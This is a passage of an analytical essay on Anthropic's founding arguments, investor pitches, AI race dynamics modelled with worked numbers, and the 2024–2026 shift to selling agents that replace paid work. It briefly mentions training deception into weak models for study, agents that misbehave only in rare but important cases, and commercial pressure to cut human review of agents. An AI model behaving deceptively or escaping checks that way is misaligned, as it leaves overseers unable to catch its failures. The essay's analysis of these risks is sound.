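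In the essay, Anthropic gave a proper argument only for its claims about rapid progress and frontier research. It touched on norms and policy but did not discuss revenue, and it gave little indication that it was about to ask investors for billions of dollars.

Anthropic based its forecast on growth in computing power. It estimated that the computation used for training had grown about 250-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and roughly another 50-fold from GPT-3 to the best models of 2023. It expected a further 1,000-fold increase over five years, or about fourfold a year. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. It also admitted that working on AI might have biased its judgement.

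That is an argument that powerful AI is coming, but it doesn't quite show that powerful AI would come without Anthropic. Computing budgets grow because companies decide to buy chips, and Anthropic was about to become a large buyer. To show that its own participation made little difference, Anthropic would have had to estimate what OpenAI and Google would do if it stayed out.

Anthropic's own restraint is better evidence. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The founders feared starting an AI race, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up a chance to launch the first hit chatbot. That makes the decision fairly good evidence of sincerity, although nobody knew at the time how much that chance was worth.

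Anthropic gave four reasons why safety research needs frontier models:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

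Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, Anthropic added, because researchers have to retrain the model and examine its inner workings.

This is a good argument for giving safety researchers large models, but a weaker one for founding another company to build them, because the founders already had such models at OpenAI. They also had to believe that OpenAI would not use its models well for safety, and OpenAI's later treatment of its Superalignment team gives that belief some support. Some of Anthropic's research also did not depend on frontier models. Its researchers had made progress in understanding small language models, and they planned to study deception by deliberately training it into models too weak to do harm.

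None of the four reasons requires a company to sell its models either, as Anthropic had shown by keeping Claude internal for most of 2022.

In the essay, Anthropic openly acknowledged the danger of this approach, calling it a "difficult trade-off". Safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but "excessive caution" could leave careful researchers studying obsolete models. Anthropic gave no rule for weighing these risks, but it promised to publish commitments that it would build models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

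The good Anthropic could do also depended on how hard AI safety proved to be, and the essay describes three scenarios. If safety is easy, Anthropic's presence matters much less, because catastrophe is unlikely whoever leads. If it is hard but possible, Anthropic can find methods and spread them. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic's job is "to sound the alarm" so that the world stops building dangerous AI systems. Anthropic wrote that it should act as though the worst case might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In that case, its most useful work would be to prove that its own products should not exist, which is difficult for a company with investors to plan for.

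### Money and influence

A rough calculation supplies the missing premise about money. If training computation grew 1,000-fold in five years, as Anthropic expected, and the price of computation fell to a tenth of its starting level, a developer that spent $10 million on a training run at the start would need $1 billion for one at the end. That is several times what OpenAI ever received in donations.

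Some of Anthropic's early backers were worried about AI risk, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder shared the concern, later bought $500 million of non-voting shares, but it collapsed in November 2022. Backers like these could pay for Anthropic's first models but could hardly fund a series of billion-dollar ones.

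Governments could have funded frontier models. Anthropic itself observed that training one cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, neither of which depended on customers for funding. The premise that only product revenue could fund frontier models was therefore a reasonable judgement about who was willing to pay in 2023.

A company that funds its safety research through sales needs a better model than the research alone requires. Researchers can learn a great deal from a model that is six months behind the best, so a company that needs frontier models only for research can stay slightly behind its rivals. A company that also sells its models has a constant reason to catch up with its rivals and overtake them, because customers can switch to the best model.

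The founders seem to have been more confident about their influence in private than in the essay. Vendrov (2026), recalling a conversation as a job candidate in October 2022 or soon after, writes in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that a co-founder said "the serious people" in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov had argued that the government would act far too late but, looking back, dates the decision to join Anthropic to that moment. Vendrov reconstructed the dialogue from memory four years later. At most, it shows that the prospect of influence helped Anthropic recruit, and it is little evidence of whether anyone in Washington was listening.

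In notes titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the essay "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk, largely because it left out incentives. Matuschak argued that founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist it needed a long justification. The essay also did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

Anthropic did write that its concerns shaped its corporate governance, and it later gave trustees with no financial stake the power to elect most of its board. A recruiter also told Vendrov that all of the founders had pledged to donate two-thirds of their equity. The pledge weakens the suspicion that they wanted to get rich, but it does less to relieve the pressure Matuschak described, because someone who plans to give shares to charity still does more good if the shares are worth more.

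### What Anthropic told investors

Little reliable information exists about Anthropic's earliest pitches. Dominguez (2026), who writes a newsletter for start-up founders, has circulated what is supposedly a ten-slide deck from late 2022, when Anthropic had no revenue and 2,500 companies on a waiting list. The account describes Claude as still unbuilt at that point, although Anthropic had trained it that spring. It is weak evidence for anything beyond the obvious point that Anthropic raised its early money on its prospects.

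The 2023 deck is better documented. TechCrunch obtained it, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) described its contents in April, a month after the essay appeared. Anthropic was seeking up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen major industries. It planned to spend $1 billion over eighteen months on "Claude-Next", a model ten times more powerful than existing ones.

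Anthropic told investors in the deck that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", which suggests that future revenue would come from spending on wages as well as software. Anthropic had made a similar claim in the essay, writing that "most or all knowledge work may be automatable" before long, but had presented it there as a reason for society to prepare for disruption rather than as a reason to invest.

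In the deck's other famous sentence, Anthropic said it believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company that believes this has a strong reason to hurry, because the leaders in such a market, which economists call winner-take-most, collect nearly all the profit.

Suppose finishing first is worth $100 billion and finishing second is worth $5 billion, because nobody can catch up with the leader. If six months of extra safety testing would lower a company's chance of finishing first from 50% to 30%, the expected cost of the tests is 20% of $95 billion, or $19 billion. If second place were worth $60 billion, the expected cost would be $8 billion. The company would therefore expect the same tests to cost more than twice as much if it believed the leader couldn't be caught, even though the danger is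 the same.

Critics have read more into these sentences than they contain. Anthropic wrote that models could *begin* to automate large portions of the economy, which is a forecast about tasks and leaves open how many people would lose their jobs. It wrote about "companies" in the plural, so it did not predict a monopoly or promise to hold one. "Anyone" could mean only new entrants, in which case the existing leaders could still keep pace with one another. The deck's phrase "AI self-teaching" referred to constitutional AI, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic was already pitching investors on models that design their successors.

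The forecast also fits the safety mission, because if the leaders of 2025 and 2026 will determine how AI develops, people who care about safety should be among them. But this gives the company a principled reason to hurry as well as a commercial one, so its concern for safety no longer restrains its commercial interests.

### Race to the top

Anthropic mainly responds to the charge that it makes the race worse by arguing that it can change what companies race for. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to prove a careful developer can do well in business, and to get its rivals competing on safety. Anthropic calls this a race to the top, and Amodei was still defending the idea in October 2026.

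Suppose Anthropic starts testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and publishes the results. Its models keep selling well, so rivals can no longer argue that such tests would ruin them. Customers, job candidates and officials ask the rivals why they don't do the same. The rivals adopt the tests to avoid losing business or staff, and legislators find it easier to require what the industry already does. Anthropic then has to do more to stand out, and the process repeats.

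This argument depends on commercial success, because a nonprofit that ran the same tests and sold nothing would not show that a business could afford them. The founders also had some reason to expect other developers to imitate Anthropic, because AI researchers can choose where they work and many care about safety.

The mechanism should work best for risks that customers bear themselves. A bank will pay more for a model that keeps its data confidential, so developers will compete to offer one. It has little reason to pay more for a model with a slightly lower chance of causing a pandemic, since nearly all the benefit goes to other people. A race to the top on catastrophic risk therefore has to depend mainly on employees, public opinion and the threat of regulation.

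It is also hard to recognise from the outside. Other developers later published safety policies resembling Anthropic's, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that those developers could have been responding to the same regulatory pressure.

### When a careful entrant lowers the risk

Some invented figures show what has to be true for the argument to work. Suppose that a company without competitors would build very powerful AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A more careful company, whose own risk would be 10%, enters the field and has an even chance of building it first. Competition makes both companies hurry, which adds *d* percentage points to the risk whichever company wins.

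The total risk is now half of (20 + *d*) plus half of (10 + *d*), or 15 + *d*, which is below the original 20% only if *d* is less than 5. The newcomer lowers the total to 18% if the hurry adds 3 points, but raises it to 23% if the hurry adds 8, even though the newcomer is twice as careful as its rival.

If the newcomer's example also leads the rival to cut its own risk by *r* points, the total becomes 15 + *d* − *r*/2. Only half of *r* counts, because the rival's precautions matter only if the rival wins. Entry then helps as long as *d* is below 5 + *r*/2, so with *r* at 4, the limit rises from 5 to 7. If hurrying adds 6 points, the total is 19%, whereas without the rival's cut it would be 21% and entry would be harmful.

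The result depends heavily on how careful the newcomer really is, and the newcomer usually estimates this itself. If its true risk is 16% and nobody imitates it, the limit on *d* falls from 5 points to 2.

The comparison should also include how the founders' departure affects the company they leave. If losing several safety-minded employees raises the old company's risk from 20% to 22%, the limit falls to 4. The seven might have replied that they had little influence at OpenAI, in which case their leaving changed less.

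Whether entry helps also depends on *p*, the newcomer's probability of winning. Entry helps when *d* is below 10*p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With *r* still at 4, raising *p* from 50% to 80% raises that limit from 7 to 8.8. A company that is sure it is the careful one will therefore always find a safety argument for a bigger lead, as long as it treats *d* as fixed. But a bigger lead probably frightens its rivals. If *d* rises from 6 to 9 in response, the total rises from 19% to 20.2%, and the world would have been slightly safer without the newcomer.

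Nobody knows the real values. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which made Google hurry, is the clearest known case of one company speeding up another. The race was already under way when Anthropic began to deploy Claude, so Anthropic's contribution to *d* in early 2023 was probably small. It would grow as Claude became good enough to take customers from its competitors.

### A formal model of the race

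*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published eight years before Anthropic was founded, gives a mathematical model of why competing developers might cut corners on safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

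Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than another team's winning, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also adds a risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

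When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. If enmity (*e*) falls to one half, those chances drop to zero and 33%. A larger *μ* also makes the race safer, because differences in ability then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

If every team in the first example knows how capable the others are, the risk rises to 67% with two teams and 75% with three, because a leader with a close competitor knows exactly how much it has to cut back on safety. This result is uncomfortable for a company that sells its models, since rivals can learn much more about its progress from a product on the market than from a model in the laboratory.

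Adding competitors can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* at one half and *μ* at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They thought dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. Anthropic's founders divided a team whose capabilities they knew extremely well because they had created many of them. They also distrusted OpenAI's leaders, and that kind of distrust raises *e*, the measure of how bad a rival's victory looks to a team.

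Still, the model leaves out the founders' main claim. All its teams have the same preferences, so none is inherently more careful, and none copies another's precautions. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, no government intervention, and an outcome in which the winner's choices alone determine whether disaster follows. The percentages depend on these assumptions and do not estimate the actual danger. The model gives a good reason to expect *d* to be greater than zero, but it does not show whether Anthropic's care and example would outweigh *d*.

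### Whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier

A careful entrant can keep *d* low by not releasing anything better than what its rivals already sell. Some early supporters believed that Anthropic had promised to do this.

Moskovitz understood from Dario Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a well-known writer on AI, discussed the subject with Amodei in late October 2022. In Branwen's more detailed account, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first. A critic of the company, citing unnamed sources, has since said that another early investor had the same impression.

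For a while, Anthropic acted consistently with Branwen's version. It held Claude back from release in 2022, and the Claude models it released in 2023 were weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, said the model outperformed its peers on most common tests, and described itself as pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities.

The replies came mainly from employees speaking for themselves. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that before joining he had never thought the company would refrain from advancing the state of the art. He remembered a vaguer strategy of thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety, which Anthropic later replaced with explicit rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other employees said in conversation that staying behind the frontier might have been a practical priority a couple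 of years earlier, but was never an explicit policy.

No written promise has come to light. The nearest public statement is in the 2023 essay, where Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These statements contain no commitment about future releases, though a reader could easily take them as a policy of restraint.

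The deck does not settle the matter either. A model ten times more powerful in eighteen months would not necessarily have put Anthropic ahead, because the company forecast that the computation used to train the largest models would grow about eightfold in that time. If "powerful" referred to computation, Claude-Next would roughly have kept pace. Anthropic could also have trained it without releasing it, though investors putting in billions of dollars would presumably have expected it to be sold. The remark about companies that nobody could catch is harder to reconcile with a plan to remain second-best.

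Amodei probably did describe some such restraint in 2022, since two people who spoke to him reported similar things. It is much less clear whether he meant it as a promise. ChatGPT appeared between the conversation with Branwen and the deck, so he may have changed his mind when the race began. In that case, Anthropic owed an explanation to the people who had relied on the earlier plan, including some investors.

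The change was gradual, according to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), written by a former employee. The letter says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and so did not witness the early part. The letter also offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have lied, which is that people who believe their company is the one most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh found it disturbing "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

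## Selling AI agents as a replacement for paid work, 2024–2026

When Anthropic told investors in 2023 that AI models could begin to automate large portions of the economy, it had no product that could do so, and neither did OpenAI. ChatGPT and Claude answered one message at a time, so a worker had to decide what to ask, copy the answer into a spreadsheet or an email, and catch any mistakes. Developers priced these assistants like other office software. In November 2023, Microsoft began selling Copilot, which put OpenAI's models inside Word and Excel, to large companies for $30 per user per month.

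By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling agents that could take on a whole assignment. Selling these agents let the companies compete for money that employers spend on wages, but it also gave them reasons to want less human supervision of AI.

### From assistant to colleague

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed from its Superalignment team, popularised the idea of a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He predicted that by about 2027 an agent would join a company like a new hire, use its software, message colleagues and work alone on a project for weeks. He expected companies to adopt such an agent more easily than a chatbot because they already know how to work with remote employees and would not have to rearrange their work to get much out of it.

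The developers were soon talking in similar terms. In January 2025 Altman predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, as NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported. The same month Amodei said Anthropic hoped to build "virtual collaborators" that would write and test code, talk to colleagues online and occasionally check in with a manager. In April Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, warned in an interview with Axios that AI "virtual employees" with their own roles, accounts and passwords could be working inside companies within a year, and that companies would have to secure those accounts.

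The Information reported in March 2025 that OpenAI was considering selling agents at three monthly prices: $2,000 for one that did the work of a well-paid office worker, $10,000 for one that did the work of a software developer, and $20,000 for one that did the work of a PhD-level researcher. The highest price comes to $240,000 a year. OpenAI seems to have based the prices on what such people earn, since computing costs probably wouldn't rise in the same steps. OpenAI had not published these prices.

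Elon Musk went further in August 2025, when he announced that xAI would build a "purely AI software company" called Macrohard. He reasoned that a company like Microsoft makes little physical hardware, so it should be possible to simulate all of it with AI. Most of the other developers talked about agents working alongside employees, but Macrohard would have had hardly any employees.

Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* treated Altman's forecast as a failure a year after he made it. The forecast now looks about a year early, at least for the companies that make the agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an Anthropic employee. Agents had first worked more hours than employees in March (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every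 one asking for my attention’*). An agent's hour is not worth the same as a person's, because one employee can run several agents at once, but Anthropic also found that individual employees produced more as they took up new AI tools.

### Replaced staff and saved time

In *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI tells customers that agents change knowledge work "from single interactions to delegated, long-horizon tasks" and uses the phrase "agentic labor". Anthropic introduced Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in January 2026 and compared using it to leaving messages for a coworker. OpenAI followed in February with Frontier, a platform for training and supervising what it calls "AI coworkers" in companies.

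The word "coworker" could mean an addition to the staff or a replacement for someone on it. The customer cases are more specific. OpenAI's best-known one, about the Swedish payments company Klarna, is headlined with the claim that Klarna's AI assistant "does the work of 700 full-time agents", meaning human customer-service agents. This is a claim that the assistant replaced human labour, not that Klarna dismissed 700 people, and many of Klarna's human agents worked for outside contractors. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again.

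Most of the other cases are about saving time. Anthropic said that Lyft, the taxi company, had used Claude to cut the average time to resolve a customer's request by 87%. When OpenAI launched Frontier, it said that a manufacturer had cut an optimisation job from six weeks to one day, and that salespeople at an investment firm had far more time for clients. Google's example for Gemini Enterprise, its agent product for businesses, was a cruise line with more than 50 specialised agents, a figure from which a buyer can learn very little about staff or hours.

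A claim that a product saves time can imply that the buyer will need fewer staff, because a support department that answers the same number of requests faster needs fewer people. Sellers have an obvious reason to let buyers infer this, since the employees who will have to use the product read the same sales page. One technical support specialist in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* said their employer had already drawn that conclusion: "my company wanted to replace me with an AI system".

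### The arithmetic of an agent

An agent can bring in more revenue relative to an assistant when the worker it replaces has a higher salary. In a hypothetical case where an assistant costs $30 a month and an agent that does well-paid office work costs $2,000 a month, the agent earns its seller $24,000 a year, about 67 times the assistant's $360.

Suppose an AI agent priced at $24,000 a year takes over the work of someone who costs an employer $120,000 a year, and the employer spends $30,000, a quarter of the worker's cost, on people to supervise the agent. The employer's total cost is then $54,000, so it saves $66,000 a year. In general, the saving is *W*(1 − *h*) − *P*, where *W* is the worker's cost, *h* is the share of that cost still spent on supervision and *P* is the agent's price.

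The comparison understates the value of augmentation. An assistant that made the same worker 20% more productive would also be worth about $24,000 a year to the employer. The seller can't charge that much because the benefit is spread over many small tasks and rivals offer similar assistants for $30. The savings from a position the employer no longer has to fill are much easier to see in a budget.

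Competition pushes down the price of agents too. Google launched Gemini Enterprise for large companies at $30 a month per user, the price of an ordinary AI assistant. If several developers sell equally good agents, the price should fall towards the cost of running them, and most of the $66,000 or more will go to employers and their customers. Only a developer whose agent is clearly better can charge anything like a salary for it. Developers therefore have a financial reason to stay ahead of competitors as well as to automate work.

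Buyers will also pay more for an agent that needs less supervision, so a developer profits from building one. If the share spent on supervision falls from 25% to 15%, the employer saves another $12,000, and the seller could raise its price by half without leaving the employer worse off.

Autonomy, like speed, can make an agent more useful. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions, and non-technical staff would have needed about half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A faster agent is of little use to someone who already has a queue of its work to read, and the easiest solution is to read less of it.

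Demand for agents that complete whole tasks reliably is the commercial incentive that most clearly helps safety. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time completes 61% of its tasks without an error, compared with 95% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. To improve reliability that much, the developer has to find out why models make mistakes, ignore instructions or lose track of what they are doing. Employers will also pay for permissions that limit what an agent can access and change, and for logs of what it did.

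Buyers can only pay for reliability they can observe. They can't distinguish an agent that always behaves well from one that behaves badly only in a rare but important case. OpenAI's Superalignment team worried about this kind of risk.

Buyers also have no reason to count harm to other people. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its tasks, each mistake costs the employer $500, and a person could catch all of them by spending $10 on each task. Checking saves the employer an average of only $5 a task, less than it costs, so the employer stops checking. If each mistake also costs outsiders $1,000, the total expected harm is $15 a task, and checking would have been worth the $10. A more reliable agent makes this worse in one respect, because checking looks less worthwhile as mistakes become rarer, even if the remaining mistakes are the most damaging.

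The economic choice between augmenting and replacing workers is also a choice about safety, mainly because it affects whether a person checks the AI's work. An accountant who uses a model to draft a tax return has to read the draft to finish it, so supervision adds almost no labor cost. When an agent files the return, a person reviews it only if someone decides to pay for the review.

### Whether developers could choose to augment workers instead

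Some economists objected to this direction before companies began selling AI agents. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued that researchers, businesses and governments have too much incentive to pursue AI that imitates human workers. Workers whom AI makes more productive are still needed and can bargain for part of the gain, but those it replaces lose that bargaining power, while wealth and political influence go to whoever controls the machines. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because the people who lose by it no longer have the power to change it.

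Brynjolfsson added that imitating human work is too low a goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job that existed then, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would still have used clay pots and had no vaccines. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who later shared a Nobel prize, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), he and Pascual Restrepo described how technology displaces people by automating tasks and brings them back by creating new ones. Demand for labour holds up if these effects roughly balance or if automation makes the economy much more productive. They worried most about "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace people but adds little to output. They thought companies did too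 much of it, partly because the US tax system favours equipment and software over labour.

Suppose the agent in the invented example costs $85,000 a year in computing and its seller charges exactly that. The employer still buys it, because it saves $5,000. The worker loses $90,000 of paid work, while the economy frees only $5,000 worth of resources. If the agent costs $4,000 to run, replacing the worker frees $86,000, which could pay for a lot of new demand elsewhere. So the argument is strongest against agents that are expensive to run and only a little better than the people they replace, and rapid progress weakens it.

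Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that one person's automation is often another's augmentation. Satellite navigation automated the skill that London taxi drivers spend years acquiring. It took away some of their advantage and let many other people earn money by driving. Developers that avoided automating skilled work could therefore end up protecting well-paid specialists from competition.

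OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American users and found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks that belong to another occupation. In one of its examples, a marketer repairs a website without waiting for a developer. AI has augmented the marketer, but the developer has lost a request, and an employer with enough such marketers may need fewer developers.

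That reply makes it hard to sort products into good and bad, but the worry about power remains. If agents can also do the marketer's job, the owner of the business is the only person left to augment. A developer can also influence the outcome without controlling it, because it decides whether to charge by the user or by the completed task, whether its agent stops for approval by default, and whether to train models to finish a job alone or to work with someone.

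### Defining intelligence by profit

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by paid work. Its contract with Microsoft reportedly went further and defined it by profit. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the total its earliest investors were entitled to receive.

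If OpenAI charged a hypothetical $24,000 a year for each agent and kept a quarter as profit, it would make $6,000 per agent. To make $100 billion in profit, it would need nearly 17 million agents working for a year, or about one for every ten workers in the United States.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it also depends on competition. A mediocre system with no rivals might reach a threshold that a brilliant one would miss if rivals sold something similar cheaply. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and did not want the board to be able to end its licences just by announcing AGI. But OpenAI had presented the clause that ended those licences as a way to keep the most powerful technology out of commercial hands. With a profit threshold attached, the clause would take effect only after the technology could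 earn enough to pay the early investors in full. In October 2025 the two companies agreed to have an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI.

### Testing models on paid tasks

OpenAI also built a test that comes much closer to the charter's definition. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a care plan, and supplied finished versions. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's version with the human one, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties, so 50% means rough parity with the professionals.

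In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% on 220 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came second, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about 15 months earlier, scored 13.7%. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a test that a competitor won. The top model scored about 74% in an updated version of the study, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. On tasks of this kind, then, professionals now usually find the model's work at least as good as a colleague's.

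OpenAI staff interpreted the same scores differently. Tejal Patwardhan, who led the work, told Axios that the test was a key way to measure "progress towards our goal of AGI". That points to automation, since AGI as the company's charter defines it could do the work alone. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, instead described augmentation, saying that people in these jobs could now "offload some of their work" and do more valuable things.

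GDPval overstates how ready models are to replace paid work. Each task comes with clear instructions and all the necessary files, which OpenAI conceded is rare in real work, in a passage quoted by Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar*. The models got one attempt at each task, and the brief never changed partway through. OpenAI reported that the models worked about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the experts, but The Decoder points out that this counts only the model's running time and price.

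On that basis, a task that costs $400 when a person does it would cost $4. If an expert then spends $60 worth of time reviewing each result and redoes half the tasks from scratch, the average cost is $264. The employer saves 34%, not the 99% implied by the headline figure. If the expert redoes only 17% of the tasks, the average cost falls to $132 and the saving rises to 67%. Most of the remaining cost is human labour, so as the agent's score improves, expert review becomes the next expense to cut.

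### Mechanize and the automation of everything

Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, says it wants to automate all work. Its founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where frontier developers can train and test their models. Its customers are therefore the companies that sell agents, and it does not train frontier models itself. At its launch, it estimated its potential market from the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, Anthropic similarly bases its own market estimate of more than $30 trillion on the value of all the work its models could do.

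The founders argue that full automation would make goods and services far more abundant, and that people who no longer earned wages could live well on investments, rents and government payments. They also argue that nobody can prevent full automation. Their 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written* argues that technologies arrive when their foundations are in place, so the only choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for someone else to do it. On that view, a company that sells only assistants is giving up the market to a competitor.

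The first argument depends on people owning assets, or on governments taxing those who do, and Mechanize's product provides neither. The second is a counterfactual argument like those the frontier developers use, but without the safety claim. It may be right about the eventual outcome, but it barely addresses how soon that outcome arrives. A few extra years could matter a great deal to workers who need to retrain and researchers who need to learn how to supervise AI.

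Mechanize drew a good deal of ridicule, including from people who worked in AI, for bluntly stating that it aims to automate all economically valuable work. That aim is closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI than the reaction suggests, since OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. The companies differ more in how they justify the goal. OpenAI calls this capability a means of benefiting humanity and has promised to share the benefits, while Mechanize treats automation itself as the benefit.

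### What customers do with the models

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses through its API as automation, compared with about half of its chatbot conversations. Based on this figure, Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) claimed that three-quarters of companies using Claude delegated full tasks to it. But the 77% is a share of uses, not companies, and a few heavy customers could account for many of those uses.

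The chatbot figures have hardly moved since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* gives 52% augmentation and 45% automation for November 2025, and PPC Land gives 53% augmentation for February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation had fallen sharply in the API data. A likely explanation is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to make up much of the API traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests that the Index counts as separate tasks. This seems likelier than businesses taking work back from AI.

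These categories also don't measure whether workers are replaced. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user just gives an order, such as to translate a document, or gives one and then asks for changes. An employee who has Claude translate one letter a week is therefore automating a task, but still has a job. When a manager spends an afternoon going through a contract with Claude, the conversation counts as augmented, even if the company would otherwise have paid a lawyer.

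For its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) measured how much users leave for Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chatbot and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kind of work. The median chatbot or Cowork user took 13 rounds of messages to produce a blog post, while the median Claude Code user wrote one prompt. The gap remained when both groups used the same model, so product design seems to affect how much people delegate. This weakens the defence that the buyer alone decides whether AI assists workers or replaces them.

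Anthropic also found that the outputs for which users delegate most tend to use the most tokens (a correlation of 0.68), so delegation usually brings the company more revenue. In conversations about better-paid work, however, Claude produced more but users also wrote about 1.5 times as many messages, which looks more like collaboration than replacement.

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT used different categories. Nearly half of messages were "asking" for information or advice, and 40% were "doing", or requesting a finished output, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Asking was growing faster, and the study concluded that ChatGPT was most valuable as support for decisions, according to National Review. OpenAI's own researchers thus emphasized ChatGPT's use as an adviser in the same year that Altman expected agents to join the workforce.

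The tone had changed by August 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) announced that AI was becoming something people "put to work". Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing tasks at work as outside it. This difference between settings doesn't by itself show a change over time. The data also leave out accounts managed by employers, where one would expect the most delegation.

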